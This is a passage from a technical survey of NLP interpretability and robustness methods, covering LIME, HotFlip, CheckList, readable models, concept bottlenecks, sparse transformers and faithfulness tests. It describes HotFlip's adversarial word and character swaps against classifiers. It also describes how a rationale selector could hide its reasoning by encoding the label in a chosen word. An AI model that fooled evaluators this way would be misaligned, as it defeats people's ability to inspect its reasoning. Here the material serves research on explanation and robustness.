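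LIME's weights for the toy model depend heavily on σ, because different values of σ can give correct fits to different sets of texts. "Not good" has four versions, including the empty one. If all four count equally and the weighted sum includes a constant, LIME gives "good" 0 and "not" −1, the same as integrated gradients from an empty text. If σ is so small that versions closer to the original count for far more, the weight of "good" approaches −1 and that of "not" approaches −2, the same as leave-one-out.

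With equal weighting, the best weighted sum also misses each of the four true scores by 0.5, because no weighted sum can express a reversal. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful explanation of this kind, even close to a single text. They suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user, which would at least reveal the problem here.

### HotFlip

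Instead of scoring the words already in a text, HotFlip searches for a replacement that would change the prediction. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of every possible swap from a single gradient. In a model that works with words, replacing word a with word b changes the loss by about

(embedding of b − embedding of a) · gradient of the loss at a

For a ten-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trying every single-word swap would take about 500,000 runs of the model. HotFlip estimates the effects of all these swaps with one forward pass and one backward pass. The estimates are accurate only for small changes, so the software then runs the model on the altered text to check whether the prediction changes.

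Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly tested a news classifier that reads individual characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the label from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%. When their attack could change up to 10% of a text's characters, the classifier gave wrong labels with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. People labelled the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% compared with 87.5%.

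Swapping whole words is harder, because the new word may change the meaning. The researchers therefore allowed only words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and left common words such as "the" alone. They found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the sentiment model had classified correctly. Some were revealing. For example, replacing "nice" with "wonderful" in a scathing review changed the prediction. But the low success rate also suggests the model was fairly robust to small changes in wording that preserve the meaning.

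The 2019 toolkit's demonstration of HotFlip had no such safeguard. It changed "I would recommend it to anyone!" to "I would recommend it to inadequate!", and the model's prediction changed from positive to negative. The new sentence makes no sense and ends with a negative word, so its correct label is unclear. The example shows that the model is sensitive to "inadequate", but not that it made a mistake.

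### What each method requires

| Method | Question it answers | Access | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How would the output change without this word? | Outputs | One run per word, plus one |
| Input gradient | How fast would the output change if this word's embedding shifted slightly? | Weights | One run forwards and one pass backwards |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline is due to this word? | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
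| LIME | Which weighted sum of words best imitates the model near this text? | Outputs | One run per altered text, often thousands |
| HotFlip | Which swap would increase the loss most? | Weights, including the embeddings | One run forwards and one pass backwards per swap, more for a wider search |

Of these methods, only leave-one-out and LIME work through an interface, and both work best when the provider returns probabilities. If it returns only text, a company can see whether deleting a word changed the answer, but not how close the deletion came to changing it.

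Word scores can explain only one output number at a time, as Madsen and colleagues note, so a 200-token chatbot answer needs 200 sets of scores. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that the same method, applied to the same prompt and answer, produces different scores for different questions about the answer. Suppose a chatbot writes "Avoid aspirin, because it thins the blood." The word "blood" probably depends mostly on "thins", which the model had just written. A user who wants to know which symptom in the prompt led to the advice would learn nothing from the scores for "blood". The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating those scores as an answer to the user's question.

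### Interpretation as evaluation

Lee and colleagues make a current version of the argument, in which interpretation is itself a way to evaluate models. They describe three uses and give a standard that each must meet.

The first use is fixing a known fault, which requires falsifiable claims about its cause. For example, a developer can test the claim that the words "tony hawk style" pushed the label towards positive by adding the phrase to other negative reviews and checking whether the predictions become more positive. A colourful map with no such claim attached gives the developer little to act on, because no result could prove it wrong.

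Interpretation could also show when a model reached a right answer by faulty means. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The translation is valid because Spanish requires a gender, the English sentence gives none, and the masculine is the usual default. No accuracy score would count it as an error, even if the model chose the masculine because it associates doctors with men. An explanation could reveal this bias from a single translation, but only if it is reproducible, meaning that the component it identifies plays the same role on new kinds of input. Without such an explanation, the developer can look for bias only in the pattern of results over a whole test set.

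Entailment models that saw only the hypothesis did well, but this did not prove that a model with access to both sentences used the same clues. Lee and colleagues cite Srikanth and Rudinger, who found in 2022 that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on the single-sentence clues. Lee and colleagues argue that in such cases, evaluation alone often cannot show what a model has learned.

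The most ambitious use of explanations is to predict failures that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose no one had ever considered gender bias in translation. A researcher who found that a model's internal representations of profession and gender were entangled could still predict errors in translating sentences about female doctors and write sentences to test for them, even if the training data contained none. The explanation would have to let researchers predict what the model will do under specified conditions.

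Lee and colleagues are frank about how far existing methods are from this. They rate four families:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and derive the answer from them | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from the activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

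No family meets all three standards. Only models that developers build to be readable, not post hoc methods, get a "yes" for falsifiability. In a study of knee X-rays, letting experts correct a concept bottleneck model's intermediate concepts improved its results considerably, but the experts had to define those concepts first, and such concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks. The paper lists three problems with features inside ordinary models: changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features can each appear to cause the same behaviour.

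The ratings do not cover leave-one-out, gradients, LIME or HotFlip, although the paper repeats an earlier criticism that explanations based on inputs often build intuition without making a testable claim. In the experiment on picture questions, however, word scores led to testable predictions, which held. A saliency map does not produce such predictions automatically. The researchers had to notice the pattern, turn it into a prediction and write the phrases.

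### Benefits for end users and developers

Supporters expect explanations to help end users make better decisions about single outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses flu and shows the doctor that sneezing and a headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to accept or reject the diagnosis. Mudrakarta and colleagues propose showing users which words of a question the model ignored, so that they can decide whether to trust the answer. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, say that such methods should serve people with no knowledge of machine learning. They also argue from the European Union's data protection law, which they read as giving individuals a right to meaningful explanations of automated decisions.

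Ribeiro and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations. That matters to a company that wants people to use its system, but it doesn't show that people accept the right recommendations.

Developers can also use explanations to remove leaked information, such as a patient ID, or to choose between two models when the one with the higher test score relies on worse reasons. They can also look for rules a model has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. They found that the model had sensibly associated "total number" with numerical answers, but had also associated "charles" with yes-or-no questions, which made no sense.

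While studying a chemistry network, the same researchers noticed that atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to a design flaw that made the network treat atoms alike if they were of the same type and had the same kinds of bonds. The example is small, but it includes every step of the argument, from an odd explanation to a confirmed cause.

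Developers can also train a model on the failures they find. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added HotFlip's altered texts to the news classifier's training data, the success rate of a stronger version of the attack fell from 98.2% to 69.3%, and the error rate on ordinary texts fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.7%. The classifier was still easy to fool, and the improvement didn't depend on anyone understanding why the altered texts worked.

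Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by the decisions those explanations make possible. In their view, even a partial explanation can rule out some causes, but each study should name the people who could act on its findings. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depended on a clinically relevant feature rather than which pixels mattered, and a developer can do little with the finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

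## The case for testing behaviour or building readable models instead

A developer can sometimes make the right decision about a model without any explanation. For example, a developer could catch the "tony hawk style" error by replacing the skateboarder's name with another and seeing the label change. Further training might then remove the fault. Other critics agree that people need to know a model's reasons, but think developers should build models with readable reasons instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote's paper on machine learning in healthcare, calls these alternatives reliabilism and interpretability by design. Reliabilism means relying on a system because it has proved accurate, whether or not anyone can say how it works.

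### Testing one capability at a time

Software engineers often test a program by checking its outputs without reading its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this practice to language models with a method and free tool called CheckList. Ribeiro had also led the work on LIME four years earlier. The user starts from a list of capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

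- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which a sentiment model should call negative.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the place name in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

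Invariance tests check for brittleness directly. Like directional tests, they compare two outputs of the same model, so they work on unlabelled text.

The researchers ran such tests on three companies' sentiment services and on research models trained on film reviews. The table shows how often four of the systems failed:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" should not be negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
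| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Changing a place name should not change the sentiment | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Swapping two neighbouring letters should not change it | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Adding a negative phrase should not raise it | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

The services date from 2019 and 2020, so the percentages don't describe current products. They do show that a model can have high accuracy overall and still fail most tests of a specific ability. BERT was right on 91.5% of the validation reviews that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end of the sentence.

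One test also found a gender bias in a question-answering model. Researchers gave it passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was the one who was not a doctor, it wrongly chose her only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. The researchers found this bias without looking inside the model, but they had to think of testing professions first.

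### How much the tool helped

Ribeiro and colleagues studied whether CheckList helps people find bugs by giving 18 practitioners two hours each to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions are duplicates. A third got no guidance, a third got the list of capabilities, and the rest got the list, the templates and a tool that suggests words to fill the templates.

| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
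|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The paper's claim of "almost three times as many bugs" is correct, since 6.2 is 2.8 times 2.2, but most of the gain came from the list alone. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about forty, yet testers who had them found less than one more bug per person, a difference that could be chance with six people in each group. The unaided testers mainly lacked ideas about what to test.

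Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, and only bugs rated at least 3 out of 5 counted. Another person, who had written no tests, gave nearly the same ratings overall. The study shows that organised testing works better than improvised testing, but no group used saliency maps or LIME, so it doesn't show whether organised testing works better than explanation methods.

The researchers also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which the company and its customers had already tested heavily. The team came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs. Some of the team's ideas were new to the researchers, such as checking whether the model understood hashtags like "#IHateYou".

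### Training on altered inputs

A developer who has found a fault still has to remove it. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) groups the usual methods for doing so into three families. Data augmentation adds altered examples to the training set. Adversarial training looks for the alterations that raise the loss most, as HotFlip does. Consistency training penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between an original input and an altered one.

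A program can easily add typos, but examples that break a shortcut are harder to write. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model to write them for textual entailment. The model must keep the hypothesis unchanged and make the smallest edit to the premise that changes the label. For example, the premise "A man is eating in the park" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is asleep", but changing "eating" to "sleeping" makes the premise entail the hypothesis. If every hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, words like "asleep" no longer help predict the label, and a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than guess.

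It is harder to know whether the improvement extends to alterations that were not in the training data. Jia and Liang's retrained reading-comprehension model mostly failed when the distracting sentence came at the start of the paragraph, and later results are mixed.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) describes fine-tuning several code-generating models. Before fine-tuning, CodeLlama-7B solved 28.6% of tasks at the first attempt, and perturbing the inputs cut that success rate by 89%. After fine-tuning on perturbed data, it solved 37.5%, and perturbation cut this by only 12%. Fine-tuning on clean data made it almost as robust. It solved 37.9% of tasks, and perturbation cut this by 17%. Most of the gain in robustness therefore came from fine-tuning on the task rather than from the perturbed data.

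Sadrieh tested transfer more strictly, by training four models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others with different kinds of task. Training on several phrasings of each instruction, shuffled together, raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with a single phrasing, but did not reliably make answers to individual questions steadier. Consistency training gave the best results on Llama-3.1-8B. On both Qwen models, however, it did worse than one of the single-phrasing versions, and its answers varied more than any other method's. Sadrieh attributes this to a failure to carry over to new tasks.

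A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which a small model's answers depended heavily on the phrasing. After training that resolved conflicts between phrasings, the model answered four of the questions the same way under every phrasing, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

The most encouraging result about shortcuts comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text. Fine-tuning on one set of spurious correlations improved performance on others that the models had not seen in training. Adding ordinary examples to the training data greatly improved accuracy on ordinary cases but reduced the gain on misleading ones.

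### What people want an explanation for

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want an explanation as a means to something else, such as justification or the absence of discrimination. This is a reply to the concern that users may seem entitled to an explanation even if testing and training work. A bank, for example, can check whether its model treats men and women alike by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Krishnan also argues that describing the problem as a lack of interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem and draws attention away from other solutions.

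Krishnan also argues that the causes of an output differ from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, compares giving a causal account of a neural network to describing your neurons firing when someone asks why you gave an answer. *Justifiability and AI* relies on a related distinction between motivating and normative reasons. Suppose a lender refuses a loan out of dislike for an applicant whose debts would have justified a refusal. The dislike is the motivating reason, and the debts are the normative one. A faithful explanation would report the dislike, but an applicant who wants to know whether the decision was right needs to know about the debts.

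This argument is more persuasive for end users than for developers, because an explanation can expose a fault by revealing a cause that does not justify the model's output. For example, the words "tony hawk style" do not justify a positive label, so a developer benefits from learning that they caused one. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

Doctors have treated patients successfully without knowing how the treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a theory implied that this would stop the cancer returning, and only clinical trials proved the theory wrong. On this view, a regulator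 should ask for trials of an AI system and restrict it to the tasks on which it has done well. Such a restriction would have kept hospitals from deciding whom to treat first with the pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

A trial can test a fixed dose of aspirin on one complaint. Users, however, bring a chatbot new kinds of request every day, and nobody can run a trial for each. Accuracy is also only part of what makes a medical system helpful to patients, because doctors have to know when to follow its advice. Grote considers opacity a problem to the extent that it interferes with ensuring that a model works beyond its original data or with helping clinicians make good decisions with machines. Trials can measure both, but only if they test the doctor and the system together.

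### Whether a large model can have a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that detailed explanations of large models are possible. Their essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, criticises mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for each task. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules.

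Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. The description will tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

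Critics of interpretability research also point to its disappointing results. Researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla performed one task, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

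The argument about length counts against brief explanations of a whole model, but has less force against explanations of a single prediction. The explanation of the sentiment error was three words long and concerned a rare case of the kind a general summary would omit. The list of disappointments ends in May 2025, before the work on readable neurons by Cammarata and others. Hendrycks and Hiscott also do not want to rely on tests of behaviour alone. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped to develop. It still involves looking inside the model, but at a coarser level, for patterns of activity across many neurons that can be strengthened or suppressed.

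### Faults that nobody thought to test

The usual objection to relying on tests is that they find only what somebody thought to look for. Lee and colleagues want interpretation to count as evaluation for the same reason. CheckList's results support the objection, since people without a list of capabilities tested fewer than half as many as people with one. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that a model can pass their fairness tests and still be unfair.

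Automation can help testers find faults they would otherwise miss. Given "I really ___ the flight", CheckList uses RoBERTa to suggest "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the user sorts the suggestions into positive and negative. This adds cases to an existing test, whereas HotFlip and Hallucination-R1 search for changes that cause errors. A person still has to decide which changes should not affect the answer, but one such rule can expose faults that nobody imagined. For example, CheckList's rule that changing a person's name should not change the sentiment would have caught the "tony hawk style" fault if the test texts had included his name.

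An even more general test would delete each word in turn and report every deletion that changed the label. It would have flagged "Posting", the header word in the messages about atheism. This procedure is an interpretation method called leave-one-out, so here automated testing and explaining single predictions are the same activity. A person must still judge whether the word should have mattered.

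### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin rejects post hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would itself be a readable model, making the black box unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while giving the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself.

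Rudin's alternative is to search for a readable model from the start. For a set of if-then rules, the search minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. One such search produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Models with more inputs are also more exposed to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

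Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, and suggests that no one should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The evidence is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Words in a sentence are different because their effects depend on one another, as in "not good".

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximate explanation can still give doctors a working understanding of a system, make them more accurate when they use it, and help them justify their decisions. Rudin concedes something similar when discussing a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin says that even a black box with an explanation would have revealed this reliance.

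### Models that select their own evidence

One way to build a more readable text model is to divide it into two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks out a few words, called a rationale, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. Unlike a saliency map, a rationale is guaranteed to contain everything the predictor used. But the predictor cannot use the rest of the text, so accuracy may fall if the limit on words is strict.

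But the guarantee doesn't cover how the predictor uses the rationale. If the rationale is "not good", a reader still doesn't know whether the predictor handles the negation or just treats "not" as a negative word. Rudin makes the same complaint about saliency maps, which show which parts of an image a model used but not how it used them. In her example, a picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost identical.

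The selector can also hide the reasoning. Because it reads the whole text, it could work out the label itself and encode it in the word it selects, for example by choosing "the" in every positive review and "a" in every negative one. The predictor would then be highly accurate, and the rationale would correctly show the only word the predictor saw, but nobody could learn from that word why a review was positive or negative. Training for accuracy alone does not prevent this.

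### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model derives its answer from named concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built one for text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). ChatGPT proposed concepts for each label, between 208 and 476 per dataset, and a separate program scored how similar each training text was to each concept. The researchers corrected these scores, trained one neuron per concept to match them, and then trained a weighted sum of the neurons to predict the label. A concept's contribution to a label's score is its neuron's activation multiplied by its weight, and the contributions plus a constant equal the score. Unlike LIME, this calculation needs no approximation.

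The table compares accuracy, in percent, with an ordinary RoBERTa model:

| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With the correction, making the model readable lowers its performance by at most about half a point, but the correction also weakens the link between a neuron and its name. For each training text, it sets to zero the scores of all concepts proposed for labels other than the correct one. Suppose that "praises the acting" is a concept for positive reviews. The negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" praises the acting, but the correction trains the neuron to give it a score of zero. The neuron learns something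 closer to "praises the acting in a positive review", so the score that is supposed to be evidence for the model's verdict already includes part of that verdict.

Sun and colleagues checked faithfulness by asking people whether a neuron's name fitted the texts that most activated it, and which of two models gave better explanations. Texts like the Michelle Williams review would not appear in the first check, because the neuron has learned to stay inactive on them. The second check measures whether explanations are plausible. And the layers that turn text into concept scores are as opaque as those of any other Transformer.

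The researchers extended the method to text generation, including a chatbot that can detect toxic requests. More recent work still uses small classification tasks for comparison. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) puts concepts at several layers rather than only near the output, and compares its results with those of Sun and colleagues on AG News, which has four topics.

### Transformers with few connections

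In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's whole computation readable. They trained small Transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

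The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. What remained, the circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

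Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure they had not seen. The model detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and comparing the average with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, the model would be right after ten tokens, when a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1. After twenty tokens the nested list also averages 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists and found that the complete model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Using an explanation to predict a weakness before any test has revealed it is the most ambitious use that Lee and colleagues describe.

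The researchers call these readable models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match leading models. They could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while even a mid-sized open model like Qwen3-32B has 32 billion weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day even though they had chosen ones that looked simple.

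*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed up with a more systematic study of models that were not much larger. It examined single weights in one of these coding models and in a model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable function of their own, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights.

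Gao and colleagues also suggest a way to apply the method to existing models. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's, so that people can read the sparse model instead of the ordinary one. The results are preliminary. If the approach works, the sparse model will be a post hoc explanation of the ordinary one, and somebody will have to check that the two compute their answers in the same way.

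## Whether explanations report what the model did

We need to check whether a saliency map, a LIME model or a chatbot's account of its own answer matches how the model reached that answer, just as we do for a sparse stand-in. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model works, from a plausible one, which convinces people. They complain that in many papers, researchers confuse the two or don't state which they measure.

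An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a negative review contains the phrases "tony hawk style" and "great fun", and the sentiment model calls it positive because of the skateboarder's name. A saliency map that highlights "great fun" would be plausible but unfaithful. If the map highlighted "tony hawk style" instead, it would be faithful, but many readers would assume that the method had failed. A developer can easily build a system that is only plausible by training a second network on human-written explanations, since its sentences will sound right whatever the first network did. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who takes such a sentence as the real reason for a defendant's risk score.

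They argue that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't measure it either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

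### Input reduction

Researchers therefore usually test an explanation against the model. If a word really is unimportant, deleting it should not change the prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted unimportant words one after another to see what would remain. (Wallace led the work on the AllenNLP toolkit a year later.) Their procedure, input reduction, has three steps:

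1. Score each word with leave-one-out, using the model's confidence in its original prediction.
2. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
3. Repeat with the shortened text, and stop before the deletion that would change the prediction.

A gradient calculation estimates all the scores at once, and it picked the same words as the exact calculation. To find even shorter texts, the program could try removing any of the five least important words at each step and follow several versions in parallel.

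One test passage says that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but that Tesla spent the money on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a reading-comprehension model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

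This was fairly typical. Questions about passages and about pictures both shrank to 2.3 words on average, and the hypotheses in textual entailment shrank to 1.5, with little or no loss in the models' confidence. To test whether people could still answer, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the models had got right and showed the original texts to one group of online workers and the reduced texts to another. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment in which the researchers retrained the models.

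| Human score (%) | Original text | Reduced text | Reduced text after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Entailment pairs, "entailment" | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| Entailment pairs, "neutral" | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Entailment pairs, "contradiction" | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The models answered correctly on both the original and the reduced texts. People's scores on neutral pairs hardly fell, probably because "this might be true" is the natural response to a hypothesis with almost no content. The workers also had little preference between the reduced texts and texts of the same length with words deleted at random.

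Feng and colleagues partly blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for answering complete questions confidently and never includes fragments that should make it uncertain. One question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave different places for the Broncos and the Panthers. The first word removed was "Broncos", which made the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 until only "did practice Super?" remained. Models saved early in training behaved similarly, so too much training was not the cause. The problem was also not specific to one model design, because when hypotheses were reduced using one entailment model, another model gave them the same label 81.3% of the time.

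The other cause they give is that removing an unimportant word can sharply change an explanation. In one question, "advertisement" ranked as the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although the program had deleted only the lowest-ranked word in between.

A toy model shows how this can happen while the output stays exactly the same. Let a be 1 if a review contains "superb", let b be 1 if it contains "excellent", and let the score be

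s = a + b − ab

Suppose a model gives a text a score of 1 if it contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and 0 if it contains neither. Deleting either word from "a superb, excellent film" leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives both words an importance of 0. Once "excellent" is deleted, the importance of "superb" rises to 1. The gradient for "superb" also rises from 0 to 1, because it equals 1 − b, where b is 1 if "excellent" is present and 0 if it is absent.

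Many tests of faithfulness assume that a model processes two inputs similarly if the inputs and their outputs are similar, and therefore that an explanation that changes between them is wrong. Leave-one-out fails that test in the toy example, yet both of its answers are correct, because neither word was necessary at the start and one was necessary at the end. Instability is therefore a good reason to be careful with an explanation but weak evidence that it is false.

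To repair their models, Feng and colleagues trained them further to be unsure about reduced texts. The new objective to maximise was

sum of log f(y | x) over ordinary examples + λ × sum of the entropy of the model's output over reduced examples

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer y for the text x. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when every answer is equally probable, and λ sets how much the reduced examples count. Training with this objective barely changed accuracy on ordinary examples. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52, and reduced questions about passages grew to an average of 5.0 words. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. But this method changes the model rather than the explanation method, and people still did much worse on the new fragments than on the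 original questions.

### An odd explanation or an odd model

These results show a problem with the 2019 argument. Brittleness is a reason to want explanations, but when a model reacts sharply to small edits, its explanations can be unstable too. Qin and colleagues saw this when they made trivial changes to prompt templates. Lists of scores may therefore work least well for the models that most need explaining.

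An explanation that looks wrong may still accurately report what the model did. A leave-one-out map of the Broncos question would not highlight "Broncos", and a user would probably conclude that the map was faulty. Feng and colleagues place the fault in the model, because its answer did not depend on that word.

The 2019 toolkit also used input reduction to find that "in downtown" was enough to keep a location tag, and Wallace and colleagues presented this as a decision rule. The same procedure had reduced the Tesla question to "did", which people would not call a rule for answering questions about Tesla. "In downtown" looks like a rule largely because people find it plausible.

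Deletion tests can mislead in the same way. One common measure, sufficiency, is how much confidence the model loses when it receives only the highlighted words. A map that highlighted only "did" would score better than one that caused no loss, because the model's confidence rises by 0.13. This shows that "did" is enough for the model to give the answer, but not that the model relied on "did" when it had the whole question.

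Testing the model on a new input can help show whether the model is odd or the explanation is bad. If "Broncos" makes no difference, as the explanation implies, replacing it with "Panthers" should leave the answer unchanged, so a changed answer would mean the explanation was misleading.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights once seemed to offer a way round these problems, because they are part of the model's own calculation. In the text classifiers of the time, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers hₜ for each word. An attention mechanism then gave each word a weight αₜ, with all the weights summing to 1, and the model based its prediction on

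α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Researchers often showed these weights as a heatmap and treated the words with large weights as the reasons for the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (Byron Wallace, not the Wallace of the toolkit) (2019) tested the habit of treating attention weights as explanations. They first compared the weights with other measures of importance. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

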